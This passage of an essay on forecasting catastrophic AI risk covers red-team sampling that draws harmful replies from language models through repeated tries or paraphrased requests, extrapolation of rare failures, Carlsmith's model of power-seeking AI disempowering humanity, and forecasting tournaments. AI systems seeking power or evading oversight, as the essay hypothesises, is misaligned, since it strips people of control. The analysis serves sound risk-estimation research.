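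The dispute is about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence. Thomas discusses an angler whose net has six-inch holes. She would catch only large fish whether or not the pond contained small ones, so her catch is no evidence about small fish. Defenders of the shadow think that humanity is in her position. But if she knew that someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes would be evidence that there were no small fish. Thomas thinks that humanity's long survival is informative in the same way. If he is wrong and survival is not evidence, only the first half of the calculation remains, and the records do understate the risk.

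Thomas's argument is stronger, but the dispute matters little for AI. The one-in-a-million figure for mammals comes from other species, whose extinctions people can observe. An event that killed a tenth of humanity would leave nine-tenths alive to record it, so even if Ćirković and colleagues are right, the record would understate such events by only about a tenth. Four years of AI history were too few to support a low estimate anyway.

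### From a clean test to a billion uses

AI companies don't have to rely on past events. They can test a model thousands of times before releasing it, and the testers will survive to record any failures. But a clean record still doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a model passes n independent tests in a row, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. After 10,000 passed tests, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model a billion times, it could fail as many as 300,000 times, though it might never fail. To lower the bound to one failure per billion uses, the company would need about three billion tests without a failure.

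All this assumes that the tests resemble real use and that each test reveals any failure that exists. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that the second assumption can fail badly. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on a later try. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models, without any tricks to get around the safety training. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful response. For the safest model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

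The wording of a request also affects how likely a model is to answer harmfully. The researchers had another model paraphrase each request 25 times. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully, but for one of the paraphrases the chance was 19%. Trying one wording once will usually give too low an estimate of a model's failure rate.

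### Extrapolating from near-failures

Astronomers face a similar problem with asteroids, and the essay on extinction forecasts treats their solution as a rare success. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and from the relationship between size and frequency they can work out how often large ones should happen, including sizes that nobody has seen strike. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply much the same idea to AI models. In place of small impacts they use queries that came close to causing a failure. The method has six steps:

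1. Collect a test set of, say, 1,000 queries from the same source as the queries the model will meet after release.
2. For each query, measure the probability p that the model gives the bad output. This can be one in a million for a query that would pass any ordinary test.
3. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
4. Keep the ten highest scores. The highest of 1,000 stands for roughly a one-in-1,000 query, and the tenth highest for a one-in-100 query.
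5. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the fraction of queries that score above ψ.
6. To forecast the worst of n queries, set S to 1 ÷ n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b) ÷ a, and convert this score back into a probability.

The line means that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the worst failure probability by the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by another third gives 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 queries, or a 0.2% chance of failure, and doing so again gives 1.78 for the worst of 100,000, or 1.7%. So if the worst of 1,000 test queries makes a model fail once in 10,000 tries, the worst of 100,000 queries after release should make it fail about once in 60.

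Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, with queries seeking information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. When they used the forecasts to choose between two models for generating attacks, the estimates tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further ahead they forecast.

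On that evidence, the method errs toward caution. But the researchers tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in queries, while a real deployment can involve billions. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* why the forecast can be too high or too low. Chance in the small test usually pushes it up. The method treats the top score in a test of 1,000 as a one-in-1,000 score, but on a logarithmic scale it is on average rarer, so the fitted line rises too steeply. A ceiling on scores also makes the forecast too high, because scores level off near the maximum while the line keeps rising.

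The line describes only the queries that the testers saw, so the forecast will be too low if they happened to miss a kind of query that makes the model fail. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred.

Schwarzer and Niekum found forecasts that were too low and others that were too high in real conversations. For eleven models, they used 44 prompts to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. At each model's worst deployment size, the typical forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246. But when they used 5,000 prompts to forecast five different scores, including the length and toxicity of replies, the average forecast was too high for four of them. Changing only the number of test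 prompts reversed the error for one model's tendency to open with an offensive word. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000.

So we can't correct these forecasts by always adding or always subtracting a margin. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) sensibly sets out checks in advance, such as whether the fit is good and whether the result holds when the cutoff for "extreme" scores changes. But these checks can't reveal a kind of query that is missing from the data.

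### Measuring very rare outputs directly

The extrapolation needs the failure probability of each test query, and measuring a tiny probability by repeating the query takes many samples. Angell and colleagues estimate it with 10 to 20 times fewer. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that produces harmful replies more often, sample from that version, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If 100 out of 500 sampled replies are harmful, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to produce each of them, the estimate is 100 ÷ (500 × 2,000), or 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals and relies on another AI model to judge which replies are harmful.

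The rarer an output is, the harder it is to estimate its probability accurately. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for estimating how often a random input makes a model produce a particular word or word fragment, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The models were so tiny that earlier researchers had run more than four billion inputs through them to get reference answers. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none for the rarest outputs and returned an estimate of zero. A method that recombined pieces of the model's internal activity never returned zero, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one output to another.

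The new method usually performed best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the method that tended to overestimate did better, and Parulekar and Liu suggest that people auditing catastrophic risks may prefer it for that reason. That preference makes sense for deciding whether to release a model, but it becomes a problem if someone later treats the inflated figure as a best estimate and uses it in a larger calculation.

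Even with a perfect count of failures, someone estimating the probability of catastrophe would still need to estimate how often a failure gives a person or an AI system the means to do serious harm, how often they would use those means, and how often nobody would stop them in time.

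## Breaking the catastrophe into steps

A single AI failure becomes a catastrophe only after several other things have gone wrong, and forecasters often estimate these steps separately. They give each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and then multiply. This method is decomposition, and for three steps the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

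People who don't know how to estimate the probability that humans will lose control to AI may still know something about how fast AI is improving, or how carefully companies test their products. Breaking the catastrophe into steps lets them use that knowledge, but it can also produce a badly wrong estimate from numbers that each look reasonable.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known decomposition for AI comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who was then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the chance that by 2070 people lose control of AI systems that then permanently take power from humanity. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining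 power would do for them. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
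4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered: 40%.
6. This is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith gives only 40% to premise 3 because developers might remove most of the dangerous tendencies by selecting against them in training, and because tests would expose many of the systems that still had them. He has some doubt about premise 4 because he expects smaller accidents to warn people first, and about premise 5 because it requires a huge jump from $1 trillion in damage, which is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He would add a percentage point or two to his overall estimate for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises.

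He also asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". Adding ten percentage points to every premise, with the last capped at 100%, gives a product of 12.7%, while subtracting ten points from each gives 1.6%. The first result is about eight times the second, yet it would be hard to prove any of the twelve altered numbers unreasonable. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

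In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to above 10%, but he didn't say which premises had changed. The closest he comes to an explanation is in a reply to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about extinction from AI. In the reply, printed in Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith says he had been thinking of revising premise 5, because worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may often be worlds in which it can take over completely. To reach 10% by changing only that premise, he would have had to raise its probability from 40% to 78%.

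In November 2025, Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that AI has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence safe, which made him more pessimistic. He describes the plan as getting lucky or having less powerful AIs solve the problem in time. He gave no time frame or new set of premises, so we can't tell which of the original six he would now change.

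### Where the reviewers disagreed

Soares and the forecaster Eli Lifland each reviewed the report and put their own numbers on the six premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% |
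| 5. Humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 30% | 69% |

Lifland's total is nearly six times Carlsmith's, although they agree exactly on when APS systems will arrive and on how bad it would be to lose power to them. Premises 3 and 5 account for a factor of 3.75 of the difference. Breaking the estimates into premises is useful even to someone who trusts none of the totals, because it shows where Carlsmith and Lifland disagree most.

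On premise 5, Soares thinks that few AI systems would be powerful enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone. He also doubts that people would learn from a smaller disaster. He points out that Covid-19 cost $10 trillion, and governments still haven't stopped the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but he thinks that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people, the backlash would be extreme, with research bans and perhaps threats to bomb other countries' computing centers.

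Both reviewers also thought that the way Carlsmith divided the problem lowered his estimate. Lifland was concerned about how many people might build these systems. He thought that six premises about a disaster lead readers to picture one AI system and ask how likely it is to take over, when avoiding disaster requires that nobody ever deploys a system that would. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Lifland suggested estimating the chance of reaching a safe and stable state instead. Carlsmith replied that this would bring in many other matters, such as the misuse of well-behaved AI, but he accepted that the report could have put more emphasis on the need to stop every developer.

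### The multiple stage fallacy

*The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives Soares's objection its name. It describes people who list the stages on the way to an outcome, give each a probability, multiply the probabilities, and get a number that is far too small. Its main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the website FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, from the early free-for-all to the party convention. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1 in 64, or roughly 2%.

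Trump won the nomination, but events with a 2% chance happen one time in 50, so his win alone doesn't show that the 2% estimate was wrong. The stronger evidence is that when he had passed four stages and two remained, the original numbers implied a 25% chance of winning, while the odds on prediction markets were 74%.

Silver's calculation would have been correct if passing one stage were no evidence that Trump would pass the next. Suppose instead that in August 2015 there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass each stage with 90% probability, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, who would pass each with 40% probability. His chance of passing the first stage is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%, as Silver said. But each stage he passes makes it more likely that he is strong, which raises his chance of passing the next.

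| Stages already passed | Chance of passing the next, after updating | Chance of nomination at 50% per stage | Chance of nomination, after updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 1 | 58% | 3.1% | 22% |
| 2 | 68% | 6.3% | 38% |
| 3 | 77% | 12.5% | 56% |
| 4 | 83% | 25% | 72% |
| 5 | 87% | 50% | 87% |

It is easy to pick inputs that fit with hindsight, but the example still shows that a forecaster can be right about the first stage and wrong about the whole race by a factor of seven. In a review of his own mistakes, quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver reached a similar figure, writing that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". He had already moved partway toward that view before anyone voted. Morris (2016), in Fortune, reports that he gave Trump 12% to 13% in early January, when at least four stages were left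 and the original numbers implied no more than 6.3%.

The stages may not fully explain why Silver's estimate was too low. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agrees with Silver's statement that he had never built a real statistical model, and argues that the data had long pointed toward Trump. A forecaster who ignored the same data and guessed a single probability might also have guessed too low.

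Yudkowsky describes other mistakes besides failing to update. Even people who know they should update tend not to go far enough, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their minds less than watching him do it. People also prefer probabilities near the middle. To match the markets' 74%, a forecaster would have needed about 90% for one of the last two stages and 80% for the other, and in 2015 those numbers would have sounded reckless. If nobody will go above 80% on any step, a skeptic who wants a low answer can push the probability of any event below 11% by adding steps until there are ten.

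Another mistake is to treat an optional step as a required one. If Silver had made winning the Iowa caucuses a stage, his estimate of Trump's chance would have fallen to zero in February 2016, when Trump came second there. Forecasters can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Yudkowsky doesn't think such an omission was critical to Silver's forecast, so the Trump case is evidence about updating and middling probabilities, but not about missing routes.

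### How much of this applies to Carlsmith

Soares argues that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will drift toward 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares tested the effect on himself. He had first assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to the steps in a three-step version of the argument, which multiply to 77%. He predicted that the six-step version would give a lower answer, and it gave 69%. His implied chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe had risen by about a third, from 23% to 31%, though nothing he knew about AI had changed.

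Carlsmith's own three-premise version gives 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%. If middling probabilities explained his result, halving the number of steps should have raised it a lot. The agreement is only weak evidence against that explanation, because he deliberately made the versions consistent and admits he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

Carlsmith listed the danger of updating too little in his report, and it might affect his own numbers. A reader who now regards the first two premises as settled and keeps the other four as they are gets 9.9%. But Carlsmith was optimistic on premise 3 partly because 50 years is a long time to learn how to build safe systems. If APS systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had less time, and the probability of that premise should go up. Raising it from 40% to 60% would bring the total to 14.8%.

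Optional steps seem to matter less here. Carlsmith says his premises give a lower bound, because AI could seize power even if some of them were false. For example, premise 3 would be false if safe systems were fairly easy to build, but developers might still get it wrong. Given his first three premises, the chance of catastrophe is 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 25%. If the chance is 2% when only premise 3 is false, the omitted route adds 0.6 percentage points to his total. To double the total, that chance would have to be over 16%, so the risk would be only about a third lower with easy alignment than with hard alignment. Carlsmith doubted that the omitted routes account for anything close to half of the risk, and these numbers support his view.

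Carlsmith deliberately limited the report to AI systems that seek power for themselves, so it excludes other routes, such as a dictator using obedient AI to take over the world. Anyone who quotes the 5% as the whole existential risk from AI therefore understates the risk as he saw it in 2021.

He also gave two reasons why his numbers might be too high. Detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, often in ways nobody had discussed. And most of the people he talked to about AI were friends and colleagues who had come together because they were worried about it. He tried to allow for both, but only roughly. Such influences can raise the probability he gives every premise at once, and the product then rises much faster than any single probability.

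### What the charge leaves standing

The multiplication rule is a theorem of probability, so the product is correct for any number of steps if each number is the chance of that step given all the earlier ones. The errors come from the numbers people put in. Some people use the name "multiple stage fallacy" to dismiss a calculation without showing that it contains any of those errors.

Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that someone frozen after death could one day be revived, and Yudkowsky called his calculation an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the number had been high enough. He thinks going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go more smoothly than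 they do. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting team, who remembered the top forecasters breaking questions into steps all the time. That is only one person's memory, but those forecasters had a record of being right.

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some events do need many things to happen. Suppose someone predicts that next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is right here, and it should give a tiny number. He thinks the skill lies in finding the steps that an argument really contains. If one hidden fact would make several steps more likely, the forecaster should make it a separate step. For the 2016 race, that fact might be "Trump is actually a really effective campaigner". In the table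 above, giving it a 20% chance raises the forecast from 1.6% to 11%.

Soares accepted that some events are like this, but he thought survival was one of them. In an example that didn't use his own estimates, someone might say that to reach 2070 alive, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If the chances of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5% and the chance of catastrophe is 77.5%. He wanted to show that moderate probabilities give a low risk when the list contains requirements for catastrophe, and a high risk when it contains requirements for survival.

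Carlsmith objected that humanity doesn't strictly need all three. A less competent research community might still solve an easy problem, for instance. This is the same mistake of treating optional steps as required, which makes the outcome they lead to look less likely than it is. Here that outcome is survival, so the risk looks too high. Multiplying therefore doesn't always bias a risk estimate downward.

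### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity might avoid destruction. These three philosophers describe four:

- In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. The money, talent and recent progress in the field all count against this.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. The whole world would have to agree, even though each country would gain by carrying on.
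- Under alignment, extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. The difficulty is that AI and people may compete for resources, and that people plan to keep AI under their control.
- Under oversight, some systems do want to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them. The more powerful the systems become, the closer to perfect the safeguards have to be.

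Cappelen and colleagues compare the calculation to tossing up to four coins, each with its own bias. If the first lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the next one, and it is destroyed only if all four land tails. The risk is therefore the product of the four chances of failure, each of which assumes that the earlier routes have failed. If each route has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. They also work out the risk for several imaginary forecasters:

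| Forecaster | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, so this method is at least as sensitive to its inputs as Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to rule out a significant risk must be unreasonably confident about the individual routes. For a risk below 1%, each route needs about a 68% chance of working, because 0.32⁴ is roughly 0.01, and for a risk below 0.1%, each needs about 82%.

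A 68% chance isn't an extreme claim about any single route, but it is much harder to defend for the last one, oversight. The forecaster must assume that AI has become extremely powerful, that nobody has managed to ban it and that its goals conflict with ours, and still give people a two-in-three chance of catching every dangerous system. Someone who gives oversight 68% without assuming all this has failed to update, as Silver did, and so underestimates the risk.

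The time span also matters. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and argue that small risks build up over that period. A steady risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 7% by 2100 but 95% over 3,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues also count some outcomes in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices. Their 6% doesn't independently confirm Carlsmith's 5% by 2070, because the two estimates cover different outcomes and time spans, and the 6% comes from assigning each step a 50% probability as an illustration.

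In a published reply, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung praises the approach but warns that it can overstate the risk. If the list leaves out a way to survive, the calculation counts futures where humanity survives that way as disasters. He gives the example of a world with many superhuman AI systems, some hostile to people and beyond human control. None can take over because the others would stop it, much as no single person has been able to destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues treat such a standoff as an extreme case of oversight. Dung replies that a broad category doesn't help if the forecaster didn't consider a standoff when choosing the number for oversight.

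An extra category for "everything else" has the same weakness, since nobody can sensibly estimate the chance of possibilities they haven't thought of. But leaving out a route can change the estimate a lot. If each of the four listed routes has a 50% chance of saving humanity, and a fifth would save it in 40% of the cases where they all fail, including the fifth lowers the risk from 6.25% to 3.75%.

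Dung therefore recommends using both methods. Carlsmith's premises are enough for a catastrophe, but one could also happen without them, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound. A catastrophe requires all four survival routes to fail, but their failure may not be enough to cause one, so the product of the failure probabilities is an upper bound. A forecaster can raise the lower bound by adding other ways a catastrophe could happen. For example, if power-seeking AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and deliberate misuse has a 3% chance if power-seeking AI doesn't, the lower bound is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 8%. If the same forecaster's survival routes give an upper bound of 6%, at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

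These are true bounds only if the individual probabilities are right. Underestimating the probability of every premise makes the "lower bound" lower than it needs to be, and overestimating the chance of every survival route puts the "upper bound" below the real risk. The two calculations also have to cover the same outcome and period, which Carlsmith's and the philosophers' do not.

### Checking a decomposition

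Most of these errors are easier to catch while building the estimate than afterward. Some rules help:

1. Define each step so that people could later agree on whether it happened. Carlsmith's "$1 trillion of damage" nearly meets this standard, while "much harder to build" does not, and he says himself that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market.
2. Before estimating a step, describe the world in which all the earlier ones have happened and ask what would best explain them. That explanation will often make the next step more likely, and sometimes less.
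3. For each step, ask whether the outcome could happen without it. If so, estimate that chance too and add it to the total.
4. Split one step in two and estimate the halves. If a step has a 65% chance, the halves should multiply to 65%, which means about 81% each. Someone who gives each half 65% as well gets 42%, and has found a bias toward the middle.
5. Make a separate estimate from the opposite end, preferably before seeing the first answer. Carlsmith's report also restates his premises as reasons for optimism, but those versions use the same steps with each probability subtracted from 100%, so they can't reveal a missing step.

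A reader who sees only the finished calculation can still look for warning signs. One is a series of similar, moderate probabilities, like Silver's six estimates of 50%. Another is that an early step has since come true but the probabilities of the later steps haven't been updated. A third is a long list from someone who had already reached a conclusion, such as a skeptic listing obstacles to catastrophe or a pessimist listing conditions for survival. Kaufman guarded against this before building his cryonics model by deciding how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

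## Asking experts and forecasters for small probabilities

A forecaster who doesn't know the probability of a catastrophe, or of a step leading to it, can ask people who know more. Risk analysts call this elicitation when it follows a structured procedure. One of the most ambitious attempts was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people spend four months estimating the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats, while trying to persuade each other.

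Some participants were experts on one of these threats, and the rest were superforecasters. A summary of the AI results, which Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But it also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so the two totals are probably swapped. Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI.

### The 2022 tournament

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes the four stages. Participants first made their forecasts in private. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next, the organizers merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once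 more.

The tournament used the 10% threshold for an AI catastrophe and defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left. The table shows the median forecasts at the end of the tournament.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
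| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

AI experts' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is about six times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction from AI is about eight times as high. Experts and superforecasters both gave about 0.004% for extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids, where there is a long record, so the gap on AI isn't because experts exaggerate every small probability.

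The tournament's forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. AI progress since then hasn't obviously made experts more worried. When the institute put a similar question to its larger panel in 2026, the median expert gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% in the tournament, though the two groups were mostly different people.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace all human labor, arrives by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters who replied raised their median estimate for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. So most of the disagreement between the two groups remained when both assumed AGI would arrive.

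These answers can also be checked for consistency, because the overall chance of extinction can't be lower than the chance of AGI by 2070 multiplied by the chance of extinction if AGI arrives by then. The superforecasters put the overall chance at 0.225% and the chance given AGI at 1%, which is consistent only if the chance of AGI by 2070 is at most 22.5%. Yet in the tournament they expected advanced AI by 2060. If that makes AGI by 2070 at least 50% likely, their overall chance of extinction should be at least 0.5%, more than double what they gave. The experts' answers of 2% and 6% imply at most a 33% chance of AGI by 2070, although they expected advanced AI by 2046.

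The inconsistency may not be real, because the tournament defined advanced AI by a list of capabilities that may be easier to achieve than replacing all labor, and a set of medians needn't match any one forecaster's views. If it is real, either the overall forecasts were too low or the ones that assumed AGI were too high.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

The institute set aside money to pay participants in 2024 and 2030 for accurate answers to the shorter-term questions. This doesn't work for questions about 2100, because few people care about a small bonus they would collect in 78 years. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed paying forecasters for accurately predicting what other forecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Tournament participants predicted the answers of the superforecasters and the experts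 without seeing them, and earned more the closer their predictions were.

Thinking a question through carefully should help someone guess what a group of careful people will conclude. Karger describes a test in which 1,500 members of the public forecast the answers to questions that would soon resolve. A third received no reward for their forecasts, a third were paid for accuracy, and a third were paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unrewarded group.

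But superforecasters have a good record on questions like those, so predicting their answers was a reasonable substitute for predicting the truth. They have no such record on extinction. Suppose Dana thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction but expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.5%. Reciprocal scoring rewards her for writing 0.5%, whether or not she is right about AI.

The participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts also gave lower probabilities of extinction from AI. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, compared with 0.38% and 3% for the full groups. This could be a reason to trust the lower figures, but the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, since both groups were about equally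 good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, so a high score may partly reflect knowing the others' opinions.

According to Karger, the institute paid participants only for predicting what others would say, and didn't reward them for the accuracy of their own long-range forecasts. The headline figures of 0.38% and 3% come from participants' own forecasts, so they are thoughtful opinions given without a financial incentive to be accurate. Hadshar's summary instead describes the long-range forecasts as incentivized through reciprocal scoring.

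### Four months of argument

The institute also gave cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful. Even so, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 did fall from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start.

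Persuasion may not explain all of that fall. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says that 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. If the most worried experts left, the median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger thinks the dropouts made little difference to the final figures, but he mentions news about AI safety as another possible cause of the fall.

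Karger and colleagues find the stalemate puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as probability theory prescribes, but think it makes more sense if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed and had little fear of being proved wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

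In the interview, Karger gives an innocent explanation for the first finding. The start of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, so people who expect very different futures can agree about the next two years. The second finding counts more against the most worried participants, because they misjudged something the institute could check. That is some reason to distrust the highest forecasts, though it doesn't make the lowest ones right.

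Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning. Teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Karger, who read along, thought some exchanges were excellent and others were like two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In some exchanges, an expert cited *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from AI at one in ten over the next century, and a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion.

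### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates online. When it asked them for percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate lies between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

It then asked people from the same sample again, this time showing them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Since 2% is 1 in 50, the estimate for AI extinction had fallen by a factor of 600,000.

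The percentages may have been too high. Most people rarely deal with percentages below 1%, so someone who thinks AI extinction is extremely unlikely may write 2% because it looks like a very small number. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told interviewers she was an optimist about AI extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

The examples may instead have pulled the answers down. A list of very rare events suggests that the right answer is also very low, and people remember "1 in a million" from lotteries. When the institute removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger isn't sure how to interpret that. These people may have been copying a number or trying to say that the risk was as small as possible.

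The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each one mattered. Separating their effects would take at least four randomly assigned groups: percentages with examples, percentages without, "1 in X" with examples, and "1 in X" without. A commenter on the announcement suggested also pairing "1 in X" with common events, such as a die landing on five, and percentages with rare ones, such as 0.0003% for lightning.

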